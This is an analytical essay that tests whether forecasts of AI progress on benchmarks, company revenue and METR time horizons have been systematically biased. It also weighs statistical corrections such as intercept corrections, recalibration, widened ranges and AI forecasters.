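That small error, however, combines forecasts made before o3, which were too low, with later ones, which were too high. Binksmith and colleagues report that the earlier median was below the 24% that o3 then scored, so Epoch AI's figure of about 30% below the result must refer to percentage points, which puts the median near 11%. Measured in log-odds, respondents before o3 expected about half of the actual rise from the 2% baseline. Later respondents, whose median was near 51%, expected about one and a half times the actual rise from the new baseline of 24%.

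The early forecasts are consistent with anchoring on 2%, but also with sensible forecasting by people who didn't know about o3. The later respondents may have anchored on something other than a score, such as the speed of the latest jump. Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

### Anchoring or reasonable caution

The two mistakes Todd found in his early forecasts resemble those in the experiments. Seeing a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step is close to exponential growth bias. Placing forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024 looks like anchoring on the old trend, but it may have been reasonable. If the old trend adds 10 points a year, the new one adds 20, and both seem equally likely to continue, the expected gain is 15 points, even though that forecast will be wrong by 5 points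 whichever trend continues.

Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. A cautious forecaster should also improve as evidence accumulates. If each new result is twice as likely under the faster trend, the probability of that trend rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% after successive results, and the expected rise goes from 15 points to 16.7, 18 and 18.9. Someone who knows the trend but always expects three-quarters of the true rise would stay at 15. However, Todd had noticed his errors, so he may have been correcting a bias.

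A slowdown would distinguish the cautious forecaster from the anchored one, as it would the two kinds of adaptive forecaster. If progress returned to 10 points a year, the cautious forecaster who had come to expect 18.9 would overestimate it by almost 9 points. The anchored forecaster, who knows the trend, would expect 7.5 and still underestimate it.

Survey organisers could test for anchoring by giving everyone the same history of scores and randomly choosing which past score to print next to the question. Forecasters who are only being cautious would give the same answers on average whichever score they saw. AI Digest's respondents saw different baseline scores, but those who answered later also knew about o3, so the effect of the baseline can't be separated from that of knowing about o3.

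The ranges people give can also help distinguish anchoring from caution. Someone who is unsure which of two trends will continue should give a range wide enough to include both. People who anchor on their best guess tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman offer this as one explanation for why 98% ranges in early studies missed the true value about 30% of the time. In the AI Digest survey, the 80% ranges for benchmarks contained the result 81% of the time on average, which fits reasonable caution. The ranges for revenue contained the result much less often, which means that many respondents were too sure of their growth rates, in addition to starting from an outdated number.

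## The tests applied to the AI record

No published study appears to regress errors in AI forecasts on earlier errors or on revisions. Prieto came closest, in his analysis of the 69 settled questions from the Metaculus tournament. In one regression, he used each question's category to predict where the outcome fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. Outcomes fell lower in the three other categories than on benchmarks, and each difference was statistically significant at the 1% level. In another regression, he found no link between lead time and accuracy. But neither regression used the crowd's past errors, and both treated the 69 questions as independent, which they probably weren't.

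The calculations below apply the economists' tests to the medians and outcomes that survey organisers have released. They are illustrative and don't come from any published study.

### Average errors

In the AI Digest survey, the log-odds errors on the four percentage benchmarks were −0.55 for SWE-bench Verified, +1.03 for Cybench, +0.57 for OSWorld and +0.03 for FrontierMath. Their average is +0.27 and their standard deviation is 0.68. The standard error is 0.68/√4 = 0.34, so the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is about 0.8.

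In a large sample, a t of about 2 would be evidence of bias. Four errors give only a rough estimate of how much errors vary, so the threshold here is 3.18. To pass it, the average error would have had to exceed 1.08, roughly the error of forecasting 50% on a typical benchmark when the result is 75%. The survey therefore doesn't establish a bias, but a substantial one could easily have gone undetected.

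Small changes to the data make little difference. With Epoch AI's original OSWorld result, t is 0.6. RE-Bench can be added by treating its scores as shares of 1.82, the theoretical maximum calculated by Epoch AI. Its forecast is then 60.4% and its result 62.1%, an error of +0.07. With all five benchmarks, t is 0.9.

Hypermind's errors lean further towards underestimation:

| Errors | Number | Average, log-odds | Standard error | t | Threshold for t |
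|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, 2025 | 4 | +0.27 | 0.34 | 0.8 | 3.18 |
| Hypermind, June 2022 | 4 | +0.58 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 3.18 |
| Hypermind, both rounds | 6 | +0.58 | 0.31 | 1.9 | 2.57 |

The second-round errors use the medians from July 2022, although the questions stayed open until August 14. Even with both rounds combined, t does not reach the threshold. The combined average also counts MATH and MMLU twice, and these were the benchmarks that forecasters underestimated most in the first round.

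The result also depends heavily on Minerva's publication date. If Google had published a day later, the first MATH error would have been about −0.67 instead of +1.94, and the first-round average would have been −0.07. Prieto checked the biggest surprises in the Metaculus tournament for similar last-minute results and found none, so his evidence that crowds underestimated benchmark progress is less fragile.

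On the same two questions for June 2023, Metaculus users had errors of about −0.22 on MATH and +0.26 on MMLU. Their average error was close to zero, while Hypermind's was +0.56.

One version of the test does find a bias. Averaging the errors within each round gives +0.58 and +0.56 for the two Hypermind rounds and +0.27 for AI Digest. The t-statistic for these three averages is 4.6, just above the threshold of 4.30 for three observations. But the test estimates precision from how close the averages are to each other, and they are closer than their own standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 would suggest, probably by luck. If Minerva had appeared a day later, t would be 1.4.

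### Effective sample size

These tests also assume that the errors are independent, but one advance can raise many scores. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results in both mathematics and programming. If n errors have the same variance s² and every pair has a correlation of r, then

variance of the average = (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent errors has a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

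m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For four benchmarks with r = 0.5, this is 4/2.5, or 1.6. More benchmarks hardly help:

| Benchmarks | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

However many benchmarks a survey includes, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Epoch AI reports that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate strongly with scores on the other three benchmarks in the survey, perhaps because all five reflect the same underlying capability. But forecasters can anticipate a shared rise, so forecast errors may be uncorrelated even when scores are correlated. In 2025 the respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified and underestimated Cybench, although both involve programming.

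Shared surprises also make the errors look less variable than they are. A surprise that raises all four scores equally does not change the differences between them, so the usual standard error, which is calculated from those differences, is too small. With four errors and a correlation of r = 0.5 between them, it should be multiplied by √((1 + 3r)/(1 − r)), or √5. For the AI Digest survey, this raises the standard error from 0.34 to 0.76 and lowers t to 0.35.

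Adding forecasters doesn't solve this. AI Digest's survey had 421 respondents, but each benchmark had one outcome, so the survey provides only one median error per benchmark. Forecasters' errors can also be correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of language models used as forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 given in the paper. According to the paper, human forecasters may also become less independent as they use AI tools more.

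Outcomes can also share errors if they come from the same source. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 71 quantitative results on AI progress and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The squares of the 16 sources' shares add up to 0.542, and the inverse of that sum is 1.85, so the results were as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had contributed equally. Costa chose the results for an audit, so these figures don't describe all AI research, but a flaw in METR's tasks could affect every forecast scored against them.

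### Misses on the same side

A sign test ignores the size of the errors and counts only how many fall on each side of zero. If unbiased forecasters are equally likely to miss on either side, the probability that five independent rounds all miss on the same side is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063

For six rounds, the probability is 0.031. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so even a perfect run has to last at least six rounds to meet that threshold.

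Five such rounds can be assembled from the AI record. Hypermind's average error was positive in both June 2022 and June 2023, and AI Digest's was positive in 2025. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated all three benchmarks with known results. LEAP's experts have already underestimated FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026, and those underestimates will stand at the end of the year because a record score can't fall.

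But the result depends on which rounds are included. Adding *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo found were mostly too fast, makes the count five underestimates in six rounds and raises the probability to 0.22. Using Metaculus instead of Hypermind for June 2023 turns a clear underestimate into an error near zero. An analyst who chooses the rounds after seeing the results can sway the result, and the sign test does not correct for that.

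The five rounds also come from four different groups. A run of underestimates by different people could reveal a widespread bias, but it can't show that any one group repeated its own mistake.

### The same benchmark in successive rounds

To test for serial correlation, the same group, or a similar one, has to forecast the same quantity at least twice, and to know its first error before making the second forecast. Very few AI forecasts meet these conditions:

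| Group | Quantity | First error | Second error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MATH, June 2022 and June 2023 | +1.94 log-odds | +0.25 log-odds |
| Hypermind | MMLU, June 2022 and June 2023 | +0.44 log-odds | +0.88 log-odds |
| AI Digest | AI company revenue, 2025 and 2026 | outcome 1.9 times the forecast | not yet known |
| AI Digest | Public concern about technology, 2025 and 2026 | −1.4 points | not yet known |

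Only Hypermind's two pairs of errors are complete, and a straight line always fits two points perfectly. The line through them has a slope of −0.42, so the benchmark with the larger first error had the smaller second one. If Minerva had appeared a day later, the slope would have been +0.56. Both pairs also cover the same year, so there is only one step from one round to the next.

Several other series can't be used. AI researchers forecast in 2016 and 2022 when AI would prove publishable theorems, but they made the second forecast before anyone knew the error in the first. Both errors are also measured against the same arrival date, so an early arrival makes both positive. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered the question about AI's importance twice, but the question concerns 2040, so the answers can't be scored yet.

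Metaculus could provide pairs for June 2023 and June 2024. In August 2023, its median forecasts for June 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU. Near 90%, a 2-point difference in the MMLU result changes the error by about 0.25, as much as the whole error the year before. The rules can matter even more. A reader of *AI forecasting two years in* pointed out that GPT-4 had just scored 84.3% on MATH by running code, when the official record was 69.6%. Other readers disagreed about whether the question allowed such tools.

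Some forecasters have overestimated progress in one round and underestimated it in the next. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high, but by early 2026 she thought she had underestimated the time horizon. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and its writers then found progress in early 2026 faster than they expected. These cases count against the claim that forecasters always underestimate progress, but the quantities being forecast differed between rounds, and some of the 2026 outcomes aren't final.

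When Hypermind's forecasters raised their MATH median for June 2023, they moved 88% of the way to the eventual result, measured in log-odds. The tournament's superforecasters also raised their MATH forecasts for 2024 and still ended up too low. Both revisions are consistent with a consensus that underreacts to news, but also with a constant bias. Distinguishing the two would require comparing large revisions with small ones on many questions.

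A reliable estimate of serial correlation would require far more data. With n independent pairs and no true correlation, the estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n, so n must be about 44 for a correlation of 0.3 to be two standard errors from zero. Even then, a test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 85 pairs. If an annual survey repeated four benchmarks and each set of four was equivalent to 1.6 independent pairs, collecting 44 pairs would take about 28 years.

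### Selection of benchmarks and misses

More data would not be enough if the benchmarks favoured one kind of error. Researchers often build a benchmark from problems that current systems can't solve, as with FrontierMath, where the best score was initially 2%. A low score leaves more room for surprises above it than below. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* also notes that scores often rise sharply soon after a benchmark appears and then more slowly. On one benchmark, the best score rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took another four months to pass 90%. Even in log-odds, the first rise was almost three times as large as the second.

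Organisers also tend to drop a benchmark once scores approach the maximum. As a result, the record has many forecasts from the lower half of the scale, where straight-line extrapolation predicts too little progress, and few from the upper half, where it predicts too much. Forecasters could therefore underestimate scores on one new benchmark after another without underestimating AI progress more generally.

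Replacing benchmarks from one survey to the next also interrupts the series. Two questions in AI Digest's 2026 survey concern the Epoch Capabilities Index and the doubling time of METR's time horizon, according to the matching markets on Manifold. Neither measure was in the 2025 survey's benchmark questions.

Revising a measure can also make an accurate forecast look wrong. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows a switch to a comparable successor if METR releases one. Costa compared seven systems on METR's last two versions and found that each doubling on the old scale corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If that held for every system, a doubling time of 5 months on the old scale would be 4.1 months on the new one for the same systems. Someone who had correctly forecast 5 months would appear to have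 underestimated progress.

Developers' choices affect scores too. Epoch AI reports that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Sarma and colleagues warn that such pressure and contamination, when test questions end up in the training data, make benchmarks less informative. Either can raise a score more than it improves the system's general ability. Forecasters who didn't expect this would underestimate the score even if they judged the ability correctly. But forecasters can also overestimate this effect, as AI Digest's respondents may have done with SWE-bench.

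The errors that people hear about are also a selected sample. Suppose forecasters are unbiased and their log-odds errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7. About 16 in 100 forecasts will be underestimates by more than 0.7, and these will average about 1.07, so a writer who collects only large underestimates will find a strong bias that doesn't exist.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, describes a "persistent pattern" of researchers underestimating how soon breakthroughs will come. It cites the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU and Steinhardt's second contest. Those forecasts came mostly from Hypermind's paid forecasters, not AI researchers, and the second contest covered the same two benchmarks. In the first contest, progress on robustness was slower than expected, and in the second, Steinhardt and Metaculus slightly overestimated progress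 on MATH. The review also cites FrontierMath's jump from 2% to 25%, but a large jump doesn't show that forecasters underestimated progress, and AI Digest's median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exact. The three examples are therefore much weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem.

Collecting bold predictions makes forecasters seem to overestimate progress instead. The four failed predictions listed on the website AI Forecast Ledger, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, all overestimated how quickly AI would advance. The list and the review cover the same field, but on average the predictions on the list overestimate progress and those in the review underestimate it.

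The annual State of AI Report grades every prediction it makes. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This gives a more complete record than grading only a selection, but it doesn't show whether the predictions tend to underestimate progress. A prediction that only says something will happen is wrong if too little happens, but still correct if far more happens than the writer expected. Each prediction also needs a probability, because being right 48% of the time is more than expected for predictions given a 30% chance and less than expected for those given an 80% chance.

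*Hurtling through 2026* uses a better format. For each of five subjects, such as mathematics and video, it names an easier task with about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If these forecasts are calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be done by then. Too few successes would indicate that the forecasts overestimated progress, and too many that they underestimated it.

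### What a decisive dataset would contain

A decisive test needs a panel that answers the same questions every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP already provides much of this. The panel would have to repeat questions whose outcomes are known before the next round. Members should also revise their forecast for every question at least once before the outcome is known, so that analysts can regress forecast errors on revisions.

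The dataset should contain each person's full probability distribution, the date, and any baseline the organisers showed. It should not keep only the medians, because Bordalo and colleagues found that individuals can overreact while their consensus underreacts. Researchers could also tell from individual records whether a change in the median came from people changing their minds or from different people answering.

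Organisers should choose the questions by a rule they publish in advance. The rule should include measures they expect to change little, and keep each benchmark in the survey until its score has levelled off. When they replace a benchmark, they should test many of the same systems on both the old and new versions. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change of scale would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, compared with the six or seven in the audit's two comparisons. More than one organisation should measure the outcomes, so that one group's mistake doesn't affect the whole series.

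Organisers should also save every version of the data. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* gives an example from 1997, when the official estimate of US productivity growth in 1996 was 0.8%, which later revisions raised to 2.7%. Professional forecasters expected long-run growth of 1.5%. That looks like a bad underestimate against the revised data, but it was optimistic given the figures they had at the time. An analyst with only the final numbers could wrongly conclude that the forecasters ignored data that had not yet been published.

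The variety of questions matters more than their number. Suppose a panel forecasts 40 quantities every quarter, three months ahead. If their errors have an average correlation of 0.5, each round gives the equivalent of about 2 independent errors, so collecting the equivalent of 85 independent pairs would take about 11 years. If the correlation is 0.1, each round gives the equivalent of about 8, and the same test would take less than three years. To get a correlation that low, organisers would probably have to combine benchmarks with very different measures, such as revenue, computing power and robustness. They would also need enough questions of each kind to avoid the problem in Prieto's data, where opposite biases cancelled out.

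Testing for a constant bias takes less data. If errors varied as much as AI Digest's, an average error of +0.27 would be two standard errors from zero with about 25 independent errors, and about 50 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of that size. The forecasting rounds would also have to include a slowdown in AI progress, to distinguish a constant bias from forecasters being slow to notice a change of pace.

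## Which corrections would improve calibration

A correction can be worthwhile if it reduces the expected error, even if no one has proved a bias. But correcting for a real bias can increase the error if the forecaster has measured it badly.

### When a constant shift helps

Take a group whose errors are independent, with a true average of β and a standard deviation of σ. If the group leaves its next forecast alone, the expected squared error is

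σ² + β²

If it adds the average of its last n errors, it removes the bias but brings in the uncertainty of that average:

σ² + σ²/n

The shift therefore helps only if the true bias is larger than one standard error (β² > σ²/n).

In the AI Digest survey, the average error on the four percentage benchmarks was +0.27 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If 0.27 were the true bias, a group would need at least seven past errors before adding their average to a new forecast lowered the expected squared error. With four, this correction would raise it from 0.54 to 0.58.

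A more cautious forecaster adds only a fraction c of the average error. The best fraction is

c = β² / (β² + σ²/n)

If the true bias, β, is 0.27 and there are four errors, c is 0.39, which shrinks the shift to about 0.10 and lowers the expected squared error to 0.51. But β is unknown, and chance variation makes the square of an observed average exceed β² by σ²/n on average. Subtracting that excess from AI Digest's figures gives 0.073 − 0.116, which is negative, so the best estimate of c is zero. On its own, this survey doesn't justify any shift. The case for a shift is even weaker if one surprise affected several of the benchmarks.

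### A shift learned from the early tournaments

Hypermind's forecasters, whose errors were known by mid-2023, provide a stronger case. Their six errors averaged +0.58 with a standard error of 0.31, which gives c = 0.71 and a shrunken shift of 0.41. The table shows the full and shrunken shifts applied to AI Digest's median forecasts for the end of 2025. Its typical errors are root mean squares.

| Benchmark | Original forecast | With +0.58 | With +0.41 | Result |
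|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 92.9% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 74.5% | 71.1% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.8% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54.4% | 50.1% | 40.7% |
| *Typical error, points* | *12.3* | *9.8* | *9.2* | |
| *Typical error, log-odds* | *0.65* | *0.67* | *0.61* | |

The full shift almost eliminates the error on OSWorld and removes more than half of it on Cybench, but it turns a nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast into a large overestimate and worsens the existing overestimate on SWE-bench. Whether it helps overall depends on the scale, because log-odds give more weight to the overestimate near the top of the SWE-bench range. The shrunken shift helps modestly on both scales.

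Even this success depended a lot on luck. If Google had published Minerva a day later and Hypermind's second-round forecasts had stayed the same, the six errors would have averaged only +0.14, and the same formula would have given a shift of zero. Someone who learned from Metaculus users' errors for June 2023 would also have found almost nothing to correct.

The shift works badly on other quantities. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem. Adding 0.58 to the log-odds raises that to 3.5%, but the outcome was about 0.6%. The shift is also far too small when progress is much faster than expected. It would have raised Todd's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 from 32% to 46%, but the record reached 94% by September. If progress slowed, the shift would raise forecasts that were already too high.

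### Carrying over the latest error

Forecasters can respond faster to a change by adjusting for their most recent errors, which economists call an intercept correction. Clements and Hendry tested this in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (1996), using a model of British earnings, prices and unemployment. They fitted the model to data up to the end of 1979 and forecast up to early 1993. Economic relationships appear to have changed during the 1980s, and the model's earnings forecasts were too high on average.

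They then added either the model's latest error or the average of its latest four to the forecasts. These are the typical errors for earnings, calculated from the averages and standard deviations they report:

| Quarters ahead | No correction | Latest error | Average of four errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 8.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 9.6% | 12.6% | 9.0% |

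At twelve quarters, adding the latest error cut the average error from −8.9% to −3.2% but more than tripled the spread, from 3.7% to 12.2%. The latest error contains ordinary noise as well as the effect of the change, and the correction adds both to the forecast. Averaging four errors reduces the noise but delays the response to a recent change. *postshock* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, cites Chevillon's later finding that the best strategy depends on how far ahead people forecast, how much data they have and when the change happened.

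Another option is to carry over only part of the latest error. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, added half of it to the average forecast of US professional forecasters. Excluding the pandemic years, this reduced the typical error of one-quarter-ahead forecasts by about 15% for unemployment, GDP and industrial production, but made no difference for inflation. With the pandemic included, the correction made unemployment forecasts 16% worse, because it carried huge temporary errors into the following quarter.

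Most of the gain also depends on having very recent information. Four quarters ahead, the best fraction reduced the typical error by only 1 to 3%. Forecasters predicting one quarter ahead don't yet have the official figure for the current quarter. When Liu and Vasnev used only errors that forecasters could already have calculated, the gain was at most 1%. Annual AI surveys have a similar problem, since respondents forecast a year ahead and their latest known error often comes from an earlier generation of models.

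Liu and Vasnev also simulated a sudden fall in the serial correlation of errors. After the fall, adding half of the last error to the next forecast made the mean squared error 11% larger than with no correction. Estimating the fraction from past data made it 21% larger, because the estimate still relied on errors from before the fall and so remained high.

### Enlarging revisions

If a consensus forecast responds too slowly to news, a reader can correct it by moving it further in the direction of its latest revision. For example, if regressing forecast errors on revisions gives a slope of b = 0.5, a forecast that has just risen 6 points, from 50% to 56%, should be adjusted up another 3 points, to 59%.

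The AI record is too short to estimate b, but applying a value of 0.5 to Hypermind's forecasts shows that the correction can overshoot. After Minerva, the forecasters raised their median forecast of the June 2023 result on MATH from 21% to 64.1%. Extending that revision by half, in log-odds, gives 82%. The result was 69.6%, so the forecast would have been too high by 0.70 in log-odds instead of too low by 0.25. Carrying over half of their previous error also gives 82%. On MMLU, however, carrying over half of the previous error would have raised the forecast from 72.5% to 77%, closer to the result of 86.4%.

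Extending a forecast revision further in the same direction makes sense when many forecasters haven't heard the news or are waiting for confirmation. It overshoots when the news was so prominent that everyone has already responded, or when the forecasts soon reverse.

### Extrapolating technology costs

Forecasters can also avoid repeating experts' past errors by starting from the technology's trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with the actual costs.

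Their method works with the logarithm of cost, y. It adds the average past change per year, μ, to the latest value:

forecast for year t + h = y(t) + h × μ

If a surprise moves the cost permanently, the next forecast should start from the new level. On average, forecasts made this way were more accurate than those that extended a line drawn through all the past data, especially at short lead times.

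In this model, each year's change has random noise with a standard deviation of K. If the forecaster estimates μ from m past changes, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term comes from future surprises and the second from uncertainty about the trend. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.1K one year ahead and 3.2K five years ahead. A forecaster who treated the estimated trend as certain would calculate 2.2K for five years, which is much too small.

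The cost of solar panels fell from $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Since 1980 the decline had averaged about 10% a year. Using forecast errors for many technologies, Farmer and Lafond calculated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The cost of coal had no long-run trend, and nuclear power had become more expensive. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of roughly three. A general correction for pessimism about technology would have made those forecasts worse by lowering them further, whereas extrapolation uses each technology's own trend.

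Some of the 53 trends changed abruptly, but not often or strongly enough to make the method useless. When a trend does change abruptly, switching to a different trend rule does little to reduce the error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared extrapolation over time with a rule that predicts costs from cumulative production. The two rules erred in the same direction and by similar amounts in the vast majority of cases.

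### Extrapolating AI progress

Forecasters need to extrapolate benchmark scores in log-odds, because a straight line through the percentages eventually passes 100%. The table shows what two simple rules would have predicted a year ahead, using only data available at the time. One repeats the past rise in percentage points, and the other repeats it in log-odds.

| Forecast | Past rise | Straight line | Log-odds | Result |
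|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2023 | 7% to 50.3% in 15 months | 85% | 89% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | about 14 points in a year, to 67.5% | 82% | 79% | 86.4% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 24% to 40.7% in 2025 | 57% | 60% | 94% by September |

Both rules would have beaten Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% on MMLU. They would have done worse than its 64.1% forecast on MATH, because progress on that benchmark slowed after Minerva. The log-odds scale corrects for the shape of the benchmark, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict whether the pace of progress will last.

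The FrontierMath forecast depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI announced o3's score in the last weeks of 2024. If the forecaster counts that jump as part of the past year's progress, the rise starts at 2% and the log-odds rule gives 96% for 2026. If not, the rule gives 60%. The 60% forecast may also be more accurate than it looks, because the 94% score is from the corrected version of the test.

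The natural scale for AI companies' revenue is logarithmic. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion in 2025. If it had kept growing by the same dollar amount each month, it would have reached about $44 billion by the end of July 2026. At the same percentage growth rate, it would have reached about $75 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed a combined $100 billion that month. *AI 2027* projected that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year that month. A logarithmic scale would therefore have removed much of the underestimate, but not all.

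METR's time horizon also suits a logarithmic scale, and the main choice is which doubling time to use. The average since 2019 is 6 to 7 months, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the doubling time was more like 4 to 4.5 months. The best model could then complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. Extrapolating from there gave 3.4 to 4 hours by the end of the year at the long-run pace, and 5.5 to 6.4 hours at the recent pace. By early May METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, and in October Todd thought 6 hours looked about right. The recent pace therefore seems to have been the better guide, although the year isn't over.

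Todd faced the same choice in early 2025. Capabilities had begun to improve faster in 2024, as Epoch AI later found, but it was unclear whether that would last. Recent data reveal a change sooner, but a few observations give a noisy estimate of the pace. Imagine a measure that rose by an average of 2 points a quarter until the pace doubled to 4, with noise of 2 points around the average. One forecaster uses the last 16 quarters, and another uses only the quarters since the change:

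| Quarters since the change | Expected squared error in the pace, 16 quarters | Same, recent quarters only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

After two quarters, the recent data are clearly better. But if the pace had risen only to 3 points, the longer record would still be slightly better after a full year, with an expected squared error of 0.8 against 1.0. Real forecasters don't know exactly when the pace changed, or whether it has changed at all, which is another reason to give some weight to both trends at first, as Todd did.

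### Wider ranges

Analysts can correct overconfidence by checking how often past forecast ranges contained the result and widening new ones accordingly. In AI Digest's survey, the 80% ranges for benchmarks contained the result about 81% of the time, so they needed no correction.

For revenue, only 58% of respondents' ranges contained the result. If errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the middle, and a 58% range only 0.81. The ranges would therefore have to be about 1.6 times as wide for 80% of them to contain the result. That factor comes from a single outcome, though, and if revenue had grown more slowly, almost everyone's range might have contained it.

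Widening a forecast's range leaves its middle where it was, so it doesn't correct a bias. But it also can't push the forecast further in the wrong direction when the trend changes. Uncertainty can be very large at such times. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. A quantity that used to double every seven months would grow by a factor of 4.7 in a year at the slower pace and 35 at the faster one.

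### Recalibrated probabilities

For yes-or-no questions, analysts can convert a stated probability p into a corrected probability q with logistic recalibration:

log-odds of q = a + b × log-odds of p

They estimate a and b from past questions. A positive a raises every probability. A value of b above 1 moves probabilities away from 50%, which helps forecasters who hedge too much, and a value below 1 moves probabilities towards 50%.

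Metaculus tested recalibration on AI forecasting systems in two of its quarterly tournaments. Recalibration improved their average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain is substantial. It is close to the 0.020 by which superforecasters led OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in October 2025 on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, though the questions were different.

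A correction learned on general questions can make forecasts about AI worse. For example, if a is 0 and b is 1.3, a probability of 10% becomes 5.4%. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI results that later occurred, so this correction would have moved their forecasts further from the truth. Those forecasts needed a positive a, which analysts can estimate only from questions about AI, and few of those have independent outcomes. The estimate would also be out of date if AI progress slowed.

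Organisers who apply such a correction should publish the original forecasts too. For example, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows experts' median probabilities for political events alongside versions adjusted for pessimism, so readers can later check whether the adjustment helped.

### Weighting forecasters by their record

Giving more weight to forecasters with good records reduces the influence of those who know less, but it requires records long enough to separate skill from luck. Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts is more accurate than an average with weights estimated from past errors, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Liu and Vasnev link part of the puzzle to serial correlation in forecast errors, which makes the estimated weights less reliable. They found that correcting the combined forecast for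 its last error made weighted forecasts much more competitive with the simple average.

AI forecasters' records are short, and they may not carry over to other subjects. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the most successful forecasters of AI did well by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write out their reasoning and then act as agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Forecasters with this record deserve extra weight when they predict the next benchmark result, but less when they predict regulation or employment.

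Weighting forecasters by past accuracy also favours those who made the right assumption about the last period. After two years of fast progress, the people who expected it get the highest weights, but some of them may expect fast progress whatever the evidence. If progress then slows, the weighted forecast will probably be less accurate than a simple average.

### AI systems as forecasters

Using AI forecasters could be another way to avoid human bias, since AI systems now rival the best human forecasters on general questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes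 less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, objecting that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the objection matters for AI questions, because a system that copies a market will also copy the market's bias.

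Direct contests between bots and people give similar results. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with ten of its professional forecasters on 99 questions. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier, and the remaining lead could easily be due to chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that make the bots.

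None of this shows how well the systems forecast AI. ForecastBench generates about half of its questions from data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices, and takes the rest from forecasting platforms. AI was one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament. No published analysis appears to have tested whether AI forecasters tend to err in one direction on AI questions.

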